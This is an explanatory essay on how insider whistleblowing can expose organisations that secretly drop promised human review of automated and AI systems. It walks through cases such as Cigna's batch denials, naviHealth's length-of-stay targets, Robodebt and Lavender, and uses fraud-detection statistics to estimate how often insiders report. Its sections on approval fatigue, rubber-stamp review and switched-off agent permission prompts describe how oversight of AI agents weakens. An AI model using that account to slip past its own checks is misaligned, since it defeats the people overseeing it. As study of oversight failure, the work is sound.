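# Whistleblowing by insiders as a way to detect the secret removal of human oversight

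## What is a secret removal of human oversight, and who inside would notice it?

Organisations that let AI systems act for them often promise that people will keep control of important steps. A bank may tell customers that a loan officer confirms every automated refusal, or an AI company may assure a government that its engineers can halt a running system at any time. An *oversight commitment* is a public, contractual or legal promise that people will review, approve or be able to stop certain actions of an automated system. A *partial defection* occurs when an organisation secretly breaks this promise for some of the work while keeping it for the rest. Customers and regulators see the promise and the results but rarely the work in between, so discovery may depend on an insider noticing and speaking up.

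Suppose a firm's AI system carries out 1,000 high-risk actions a week, such as large payments or changes to software that customers rely on. The firm promises that a trained person approves each one, but it lets 50 a week (5%) through without review and doesn't tell anyone outside the firm. Forty people work close enough to the process that they could know: reviewers, engineers, managers, compliance staff and a few contractors. They may not all know, because most of them see only one part of the process, and that part may look normal.

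### Approval, monitoring and later review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its operation calls for it, to reduce the risks sufficiently. "Deliberate" here means that someone has to assign particular people to the job and train them. Real oversight therefore involves named people with working hours and training records.

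Human oversight depends heavily on when the person can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approval before an action to a gate, because nothing happens without the person's consent. Monitoring during operation is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can interrupt it. Review afterwards, through daily logs or weekly audits, can only change what the system does next. On a widely used scale of automation, a computer that waits for approval sits one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to object. Baum and Laux point out that this small step gives the human a different kind of role. If the reviewer is away, the first system stops and the second carries on. A firm could make that change with a few lines of software, and the reviewer's screen might look almost the same.

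Firms can have honest reasons to loosen control. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requiring human approval of every action is the strongest arrangement but also the slowest, and it is unworkable for an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself over a long task. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default, and many expected a move towards monitoring as confidence in the systems grows. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic told users of its programming agent that an automated check would, by default, replace their approval of individual commands. Announcing a change like this is not a breach, but a firm commits one if it changes its practice while leaving its old promise in place.

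### Why a firm would do it, and why a rival would care

Review takes time, and firms usually buy AI systems to save time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, describes oversight and time savings as incompatible for general-purpose AI, because meaningful oversight takes up the attention and expertise that automation was supposed to free. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, a figure that a manager under pressure will notice. The check itself may account for less than that, since people who chose to switch may differ from those who did not.

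In the example, skipping 50 average cases would save only a twentieth of the reviewers' time, which seems a small benefit for the risk of exposure. The temptation is stronger if the 50 cases hold everything up because they arrive at night, take an hour each, or belong to a customer who will not wait, and these may well be the cases that most need human review.

Competition adds to the pressure to remove human oversight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand more control to AI. A firm that believes this and suspects its rivals have dropped human review has a reason to drop it too, whether or not the suspicion is correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty between states, where a government may refuse to restrain its AI development if it cannot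 trust others to do the same, because restraining only itself could leave it at a disadvantage. Rivals would find it easier to keep a promise of restraint if they could check that others were keeping theirs.

Some insiders will also think the review was worthless, and they can cite evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were working in a test environment where nothing of their own was at stake, so the result is weak evidence about trained approvers of large payments. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But an engineer who has read those figures may find it hard to see a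 skipped approval as a wrong worth reporting.

### Four forms of partial defection

Oversight usually involves several jobs. According to Gaube and colleagues, an operator may watch individual outputs, a domain expert may handle borderline cases, developers may track the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer may monitor communication between front-line staff and developers. Who could notice the secret removal of oversight depends on how the firm carries it out.

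Someone can secretly remove part of human oversight by writing a rule that lets certain actions proceed without review, such as those with a low risk score or those that arrive after 6 p.m. The engineers who maintain the software can read the rule, and a manager probably asked for it. Reviewers may not notice, because they still properly review every case in their queue, even if it holds 950 cases instead of 1,000. The rule stays in the code's history, and the other 50 actions appear in the system's records with no approval, or with one from an automated account or an employee who was off duty. Sometimes reviewers create gaps like this themselves. Anthropic found that 62% of its programming agent's users had at some time switched off the permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). Staff who have done something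 similar at work have a motive to keep quiet about it.

In **nominal review**, the firm records a human approval although the person did not examine the case. The reviewers are the first to know, at least about their own approvals. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how nominal supervision can become a rubber stamp where volume or pressure is high, with the machine supplying both the options and the default answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call one cause approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

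A high approval rate proves little, since most requests may be harmless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that better signs are a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors and a low catch rate on faults the organisation planted on purpose. The time each approval took is also useful evidence. Tired reviewers are not deceiving anyone, but their fatigue becomes part of a defection when managers know about it and keep promising real review. The wording of a law can encourage nominal review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) observes that rules against "solely" automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, read literally, stop applying as soon as any human takes a nominal part.

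**The firm may run a second process outside the declared one.** It reviews everything in the system it has declared, but runs similar work elsewhere, perhaps through a subsidiary or on a separate copy of the model. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. A verifier has to check that the declared activity follows the rules, and then establish that no undeclared activity exists. Reviewers and compliance staff attached to the declared system have no reason to come across the other one. The engineers who run it know, and so may data-centre staff, suppliers, or an accountant who wonders about a computing bill. The likely traces are computing bills, network traffic and results that match no declared case. Baker and colleagues write about activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, and they doubt that methods relying on personnel would work well for small deployments,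 which need few people. That doubt would apply to a process that takes only fifty actions a week.

**Staffing can be too thin for real review.** The firm keeps the review process in place but employs too few reviewers. If a proper examination takes 12 minutes, reviewing 1,000 actions a week takes 200 hours, or five people working 40 hours each. With two people, each case gets less than five minutes. The reviewers experience this every day, and the managers who set the rosters and any agency that supplies the staff also see it. The evidence is in budgets, working hours and the length of the queue. This is probably the easiest of the four forms to see and the hardest to call a breach, because nobody ordered the reviewers to skip a case.

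Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act also divides the duties. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the provider must design a system that people can effectively oversee, while the organisation using it (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. So the provider's engineers, who may know how long a proper review takes, may never see the deployer's staff roster.

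### What has to happen before a report does any good

An *insider* here is an employee, former employee, contractor or supplier who learns of a practice through work. The European Commission's anti-fraud glossary entry *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* likewise includes people who are merely in contact with an organisation through their work, and notes that they are often the first to know of a threat to the public interest. *Whistleblowing* is an insider's deliberate report of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

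The management scholars Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, broke whistleblowing down into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and whether to report it; the organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. To judge how well whistleblowing detects a hidden practice, it helps to divide the process a little differently, into five steps:

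1. Someone sees the practice.
2. That person recognises it as a breach.
3. The person decides to report it.
4. The recipient believes the report.
5. The recipient acts.

If any step fails, the practice continues.

Insiders are especially likely to miss a defection when it is partial. Near and Miceli expect observers to judge an activity wrongful more readily when the evidence is unambiguous and when the activity conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones. In the example, 95% of the actions go as promised, and a single missing approval looks like a software fault. The engineer who wrote the rule may never have read the contract that forbids it. Baker and colleagues propose a remedy for international agreements that would also suit firms, which is to let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has claimed so that they can compare it with their daily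 work.

The decision to report also depends on the evidence. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) draws on questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had observed alleged wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence and the matter was serious. Fifty unreviewed actions that have so far harmed nobody may be neither convincing evidence of wrongdoing nor serious. People also consider whether a report would change anything. In a survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% put this among their two most important considerations, and about 40% chose protection from *retaliation*, meaning dismissal, demotion, legal threats or other harm done to someone for reporting. The survey dates from 1981 and records what government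 staff said would influence them, so it is weak evidence of what an engineer at an AI company would do now.

An insider who comes forward may not be believed. Near and Miceli note that listeners can attribute a complaint to resentment or dismiss the fault as a technicality. Even a recipient who believes the complaint may lack the authority to investigate it, or may be the manager who ordered the rule.

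Much therefore depends on whom the insider tells. The EU's whistleblower directive distinguishes an *internal report*, made within the organisation, from an *external report*, made to a competent authority, and a *public disclosure*, made to the press or the public. It covers reports of reasonable suspicions and of attempts to conceal a breach. Some earlier writers reserved the word whistleblowing for complaints that leave the organisation. Near and Miceli include internal complaints, and observe that some people start inside and go public only when nothing happens. The difference matters a great deal to a rival, because if an engineer complains internally and the firm quietly restores the missing reviews, the report has worked but the rival never learns of the breach.

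### Logs and audits

The main alternatives to insiders are records and people who check them. A *decision log* records what a system did and who approved it. An *audit* is a check of records, systems or staff by someone who does not run them. A log can cover all 1,000 actions every week, and it does not require an employee to risk her career. But the firm that made the promise usually keeps the log as well, and an entry can show that a reviewer clicked "approve" without showing that she read anything.

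Auditors can learn more by testing the entries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the human agreed with the machine, which could expose rubber-stamping. But if the auditor draws the sample from the list of approvals, she would miss the 50 skipped cases, because they are not on it. She would need a separate count of the actions, such as one from the bank that made the payments, and even a perfect count for the declared system would not reveal a second, undeclared system. An insider can tell her which list is incomplete. Potential whistleblowers also make records harder to falsify, as Baker and colleagues argue about financial audits, because an organisation that forges its documents is likely to need help from people who could report the forgery.

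## Have insiders exposed hidden automation before?

Several organisations have claimed that a person judged each case when that person had barely looked at it. Insiders helped expose most of the well-known examples, but often years late, and sometimes only after a customer, lawyer or reporter had started asking questions.

### Foreclosure affidavits in the United States

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually supports its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who has personally checked the loan records. Around the time of the housing crisis, employees of large mortgage companies signed these statements in bulk without reading the files. The press called this robo-signing, although people did the signing and the practice needed little software. It was nominal review on a very large scale, because the courts received signatures without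 the individual checks that the law required.

Much of the exposure came from depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in a Florida case in 2009 and a Maine case in 2010. He said he signed thousands of documents a month and did not check the figures in them. Thomas Cox, who questioned him in Maine, was a volunteer lawyer defending a woman facing foreclosure. GMAC suspended evictions in many states in September 2010, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures. In 2012 five mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

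Stephan was an insider but not a whistleblower, since he described the practice only when a lawyer asked about it in a deposition. His colleagues and the notaries who stamped the papers also knew how the team worked. A Florida court had sanctioned GMAC over its affidavits in 2006, four years before the scandal, but the signing continued. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court condemned the practice but upheld a lower court's refusal to hold the lender in contempt.

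### Cigna's batch denials

At the health insurer Cigna, doctors signed decisions that software had prepared, much as the robo-signers had signed papers prepared by other people. Insurance laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that a Cigna process called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") bypassed this step. A computer compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and picked out the mismatches. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening a file, and a former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

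According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, so they can't have been reading the files. Three of the doctors signed about 264,000 refusals in two months.

The practice was openly known inside Cigna. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, described and defended it to the reporters under his own name. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Some executives had wondered whether such fast refusals were legal, so they sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it, according to a former executive who helped to conceive the programme. After that, an employee who thought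 the practice was a breach would have had to disagree with Cigna's lawyers. Cigna had used the system for more than a decade when the story appeared.

Customers had little chance of discovering it. Most of the refused bills were for a few hundred dollars, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, who did appeal, was himself a doctor. A vaguely worded letter refusing to pay for his $350 blood test made him suspect that the doctor who signed it had taken little care, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer decided in his favour. But he could judge only his own letter, and it took internal spreadsheets and former employees to show that the same doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in a month.

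Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

ProPublica reported that members of Congress later questioned the process in a letter. Patients sued in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, and let other parts of the case continue. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the original plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. A patient can't tell from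 a refusal which process produced it, so even one whose claim PxDx denied may need the company's records to find out.

The lawsuit has since opened up far more of those records than any employee could. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and lawyers had begun questioning its staff under oath. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million people. The court scheduled the trial for November 2027, and nobody has yet proved in court that the process was unlawful.

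### Discharge dates at naviHealth

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, told members of its private Medicare plans for older people that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. From July 2019 it also used nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which it bought the following year. The program compares a patient with a database of about 6 million others and predicts when the patient will be ready to leave a nursing home. Patients and their families say the program in effect made the decisions. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide and that medical directors make every adverse decision.

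At naviHealth, case managers spoke to patients and assembled their medical records, and a company doctor made the final decision on payment. The dispute is over whether their judgement could change the result. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated this in 2023 for the health news outlet STAT, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Internal documents showed that in 2022 case managers had a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the program predicted, and that in 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. If the program allotted ten patients 100 days between them, the 2023 target allowed them no more than 101 in total. Managers could still argue for longer stays, but each extension they won counted against them.

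Employees had complained long before any of this became public. In 2021, staff in at least two states protested in internal messages that the company was ending payment for patients who were plainly too ill to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. They said one doctor kept overturning their recommendations. A supervisor answered that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could. The staff had in effect reported that the doctor's review was nominal, and the supervisor appears to have believed them but treated poor decisions as inevitable given the volume of cases. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints, so they may never have gone higher than the supervisor.

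Most of the former employees who spoke to STAT did so anonymously because they feared legal or professional consequences. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, gave her name. She said that naviHealth had dismissed her for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. The dismissal came before she spoke to the press, so it was not retaliation for doing so, but it shows what a case manager could risk by ignoring the target. The company said that it judged employees on several measures, not on the target alone.

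Outsiders had noticed a pattern before these employees appeared in print. STAT's first article, in March 2023, drew on court filings, federal records, confidential company documents and the experience of families and hospitals. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represented patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the program's report only after filing a legal complaint. In July, STAT published an article based on accounts from former naviHealth staff. A later article grew out of employee tips about secret rules that kept some patients out of rehabilitation altogether, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. Press coverage may have encouraged insiders to come forward by showing them that someone outside would listen.

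UnitedHealth told the court that naming everyone involved in deciding to issue notices ending coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Yet nearly four years passed between the first use of the program and STAT's first article. Many of these employees may have seen only their own cases and known nothing of what the insurer had promised its members.

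Patients' families sued in November 2023, on the day STAT published its account of the 1% target, and STAT (2026) says the lawsuit stemmed from its series. The judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract proceed, because UnitedHealth had stated in its own documents who would make the decisions. Without that written commitment to oversight, the patients' case might have failed. The March 2026 order also requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the program to replace doctors, and to name the members of its internal AI review board, but not to disclose the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the program. The increase is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether a doctor read the files.

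The plaintiffs also argue, in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they were paying for. By this argument, even someone whose claim UnitedHealth paid in full would have suffered a loss. In August 2026 the company asked to add a new defence to this argument, and the plaintiffs objected that it was far too late. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the request to proceed as a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, more than eight years after UnitedHealth started using the program. Members of another insurer, Humana, have brought a similar suit over the same software in Kentucky, according to Kelly in *Amid Lawsuits, Regulatory Scrutiny, AI Is Risky Business for Medicare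 Advantage Plans*.

The 90% error rate that many posts about the case attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The complaint alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients did so. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. The low appeal rate matters more for detection, because an appeals system reveals very little about how a company makes decisions that almost nobody challenges.

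### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that claimed money back from people on welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced it from a proposal in 2014 to its collapse in 2019. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job, averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing and was entitled to benefits. The system could then treat those benefits as a debt.

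Officers had previously looked into mismatches like this, for example by contacting employers. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to prove the computer wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government openly automated the process and even boasted of the savings, so Robodebt was not fully a secret removal of human review. But the public did not know that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging alone would not be lawful.

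Front-line staff recognised the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the inquiry that she had raised concerns inside the department and written to its most senior official in 2017. The debts continued. By then recipients were comparing their letters online and newspapers were reporting on them, with some help from anonymous staff. External checks also worked poorly. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few people learned of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The Royal Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, when his office examined the scheme.

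The government conceded that such a debt was unlawful only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient with legal-aid lawyers. A class action then led it to repay or cancel debts for hundreds of thousands of people. In 2025, after the inquiry revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Lavender and the Israeli army

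In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers were supposed to approve each target, but the sources said that some spent about 20 seconds on the decision, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that the army knew from a sample check that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

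The army denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. The UN Secretary-General said he was deeply troubled by the reports. Six people describing the same routine are stronger evidence than one, but they remained anonymous, and the same reporter interviewed them all and chose what to publish. Outsiders can't inspect the approval records, and no court has compelled the army to produce documents about Lavender, although American judges have compelled the two insurers to produce documents in their cases.

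### Who came first

The order of events differs from case to case, and in some it isn't entirely clear.

| Case | Time before wide exposure | What first brought it out | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-signing | At least 4 years | A homeowner's lawyer questioning an employee under oath | A court sanction in 2006; the practice continued |
| PxDx | More than 10 years | Reporters using internal records and former staff | Executives had doubts; company lawyers approved the process |
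| nH Predict | Nearly 4 years | Patients, their lawyers and reporters; former staff followed | Staff complained in 2021; the refusals continued |
| Robodebt | Months for the false debts, about 3 years for the official admission | Recipients and reporters, with some help from staff | Legal advice in 2014 and later staff concerns; officials pressed on |
| Lavender | About 6 months | Intelligence officers speaking to a reporter | None publicly known |

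Lavender is the only case in which insiders were clearly the first to expose the automation. Insiders were also indispensable in exposing PxDx, although ProPublica doesn't say whether a patient or an employee first alerted its reporters. In the other three cases, the people harmed by the decisions, or others acting for them, did most of the early work. An early report isn't guaranteed even when many employees know what is happening. Many engineers knew about the software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, yet outside researchers exposed it by measuring cars' emissions on the road.

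Insiders usually added proof of a pattern. Van Terheyden could show only that one letter was careless, while Cigna's spreadsheet covered hundreds of thousands of refusals. Lawsuits can produce more of the same kind of proof, but they are slow, and someone has to suspect enough to sue. The naviHealth case needed both insiders and a lawsuit. Former employees and leaked documents helped to start the suit, and the court is now forcing the disclosure of records that those employees probably never saw.

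The table leaves out organisations that skipped their reviews and were never caught, so we can't use its five cases to estimate what share of such practices insiders expose, and the delays it lists are probably shorter than the true average. It also makes internal warnings look less effective than they are, because a complaint that led a manager to restore proper reviews would not have made the news.

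In most of these cases, too, the organisation routinely handled a whole category of decisions this way, and the decisions hurt people who had a reason to object. By contrast, the firm in the running example skips 50 approvals out of 1,000, and most of those payments or software changes may turn out fine. A patient whose insurer refuses her claim gets a letter, but a customer whose payment went through without the promised review sees nothing suspicious. The firm's own staff are therefore almost the only people who could know.

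## How often do insiders, auditors and records uncover hidden misconduct?

Researchers have counted how thousands of financial frauds came to light, and some have tried to estimate how many never do. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for secret removals of human oversight, and a few well-known cases can't show how often insiders expose a hidden practice. The fraud figures are therefore the best starting point, although they need some adjustment.

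### Frauds against employers

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In all of them, people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, for example by submitting false invoices or taking bribes.

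Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15% and managers found 13% through their own reviews, while external auditors and automated monitoring of transactions each found 5% or less. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employees' tips revealed about 24% of the frauds (55% of 43%). The true figure is probably a little higher, because another 14% of tips were anonymous and some of those may have come from employees.

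The methods that found the most frauds were not the fastest:

| How the fraud first came to light | Typical (median) time before detection |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Reconciling accounts | 8 months |
| Tips | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 12 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 24 months |

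Automated monitoring caught few frauds but caught them early, perhaps because it works best on frauds that show up in the data from the start. In the running example, the firm would let through about 1,500 actions without review in 7 months and about 2,600 in 12 months.

Organisations with a formal channel for reporting fraud typically discovered it after 11 months, and those without one after 17. Well-run organisations are probably more likely to have such a channel, so the channel may not explain the whole difference.

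Records are less useful when the wrongdoer can change them. Offenders tried to conceal the fraud in 89% of ACFE's cases. They created false electronic files in 28% of all cases, altered genuine ones in 28%, and deleted or withheld them in 17%. A firm that keeps its own decision log could also falsify, alter, delete or withhold entries.

All these percentages describe frauds that somebody discovered and a member of the association investigated. The data leave out frauds that stayed hidden or that a manager dealt with quietly. So 43% is the share of these known frauds that were discovered through a tip, and the chance that someone will report any particular fraud could be much lower.

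The employer was the victim in these cases, so an employee who reported a colleague's false invoices was helping the company, and her manager probably wanted to know. In a partial defection the company benefits, at least at first, and her manager may have ordered it. Frauds by owners and executives may be the nearest comparison in the data. They typically lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary staff. Senior people can overrule controls, and they are often the ones who would receive a complaint.

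Frauds that involved more people did not come to light any sooner: they typically lasted 12 months whether one, two, or three or more people took part. All of these people had something to hide, so we can't infer from this how honest bystanders behave. But it is a reason to doubt that a secret will get out soon just because many people know it, especially if they took part. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of cases without reading them have also taken part and have something to hide.

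### Frauds by large companies

Other researchers have studied frauds in which the company itself misled people. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, investigated who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. According to their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010), each company had more than $750 million in assets, and the sample includes Enron and WorldCom. They collected the cases from shareholder lawsuits, removed the frivolous ones, and read the history of each fraud to identify who had revealed it. Specialist lawyers tend to sue whenever a large company's share price drops sharply, so the sample probably includes most of the big frauds that became public.

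Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) reports that companies' own governance uncovered 64 of 216 frauds, or about 30%, and other sources uncovered the remaining 152. Employees uncovered the largest share of those 152, at 17%. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, uncovered 15%, and financial analysts 14%. The media and industry regulators uncovered 13% each, auditors 11%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7%.

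These shares appear to cover only 152 of the 216 frauds, because they add up to about 100% without the 64 that companies revealed themselves. If so, employees exposed about 26 of the 216 (12%) and auditors about 17 (8%). Employees exposed slightly more frauds than any other group outside the companies' own governance, but most frauds came to light without them.

The 12% may understate what employees contributed. If an employee complained internally and the company then admitted the fraud, the researchers would probably have credited the company. ACFE counts internal tips, which may be one reason employees' share is higher in its figures.

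Auditors' results can also change when the law gives them more to do. In an earlier version of the research, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) calculated that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards. That version also attributed 14% of cases to auditors and 19% to employees, so the exact shares depend on the researchers' choices. An auditor whose contract requires her to test human review might do better than these figures suggest, because financial auditors had no such task.

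### The frauds that nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to look hard for old frauds, as did journalists, investors and the companies' own directors, while other companies faced less suspicion.

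The method rests on two assumptions. Before the scandal, fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. The share of fraud that people normally detect is then:

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

Suppose people discovered old frauds at 6% of Andersen's former clients but at 2% of other companies. If the true rate was 6% in both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught a third of the fraud.

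Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimated detection rates of 29% for frauds that auditors helped to reveal, 34% for serious corrections to published accounts, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. Their best estimate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to catch those kinds of misconduct.

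They tested the first assumption with eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. These results suggest that Andersen's clients were not simply more dishonest.

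Some frauds must have escaped even the extra scrutiny, so the second assumption is almost certainly too strong and the true detection rate is probably below 33%. The estimate is also uncertain because only 21 frauds fell into the auditor-detected category and the data are more than twenty years old. The companies also settled out of court, so nobody proved that they meant to deceive.

If large companies commit 300 frauds, 100 come to light, and employees expose 12% of those 100, then employees expose 4% of all the frauds. This calculation is rough because the two estimates behind it use different definitions of fraud, and the 12% omits complaints that companies resolved internally. Even so, employees can be one of the most important sources of exposure and still fail to expose most fraud.

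Some of the lawsuits were over undisclosed lawbreaking, which is more like a broken oversight commitment than false accounts are. The auction house Sotheby's fixed prices with its rival Christie's, and shareholders sued because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on this. Its accounts broke no accounting rules. Failures to disclose some other breach of the law made up 35% of the securities frauds in the 2010 research. Dyck and colleagues think the scrutiny after Andersen's collapse probably did not expose all such cases. A new auditor who checks revenue and debts has little reason to look for a price-fixing deal or to ask whether anyone reviewed the previous night's payments.

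### Why people who know stay silent

Counting the frauds that were discovered doesn't show how many employees knew and told nobody, but surveys can help with this. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, have both asked workers whether they have seen wrongdoing, whether they reported it and what happened next. In surveys like these, some workers regularly say they saw something and kept quiet, and others say they reported it and suffered for it.

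Such surveys can make employees look more willing to report than they are. A person who watched a breach without recognising it will say she has seen no misconduct, so the survey doesn't count her among those who stayed silent. In a partial defection, most of the staff could be in this position, including the engineer who maintains an exemption rule.

Fear is an obvious reason for insiders to stay silent. In the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied in 2010, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names alleged that the company had retaliated by firing them, pushing them into leaving or significantly changing their duties, according to Business Ethics. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". Auditors who exposed frauds were also more likely to lose clients.

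The 82% is based on allegations by employees who publicly exposed major frauds at large companies, so we can't conclude that four in five people who report misconduct will suffer for it. Somebody who quietly asks her manager about 50 missing approvals runs a smaller risk. But she may have heard of the famous cases, and she is unlikely to know what happened to people who raised concerns quietly.

Employees may also stay silent because they expect nothing to change. Among federal staff surveyed in 1981, this concern was more common than fear of retaliation. Anyone at naviHealth who saw that the 2021 complaints achieved little had little reason to complain again.

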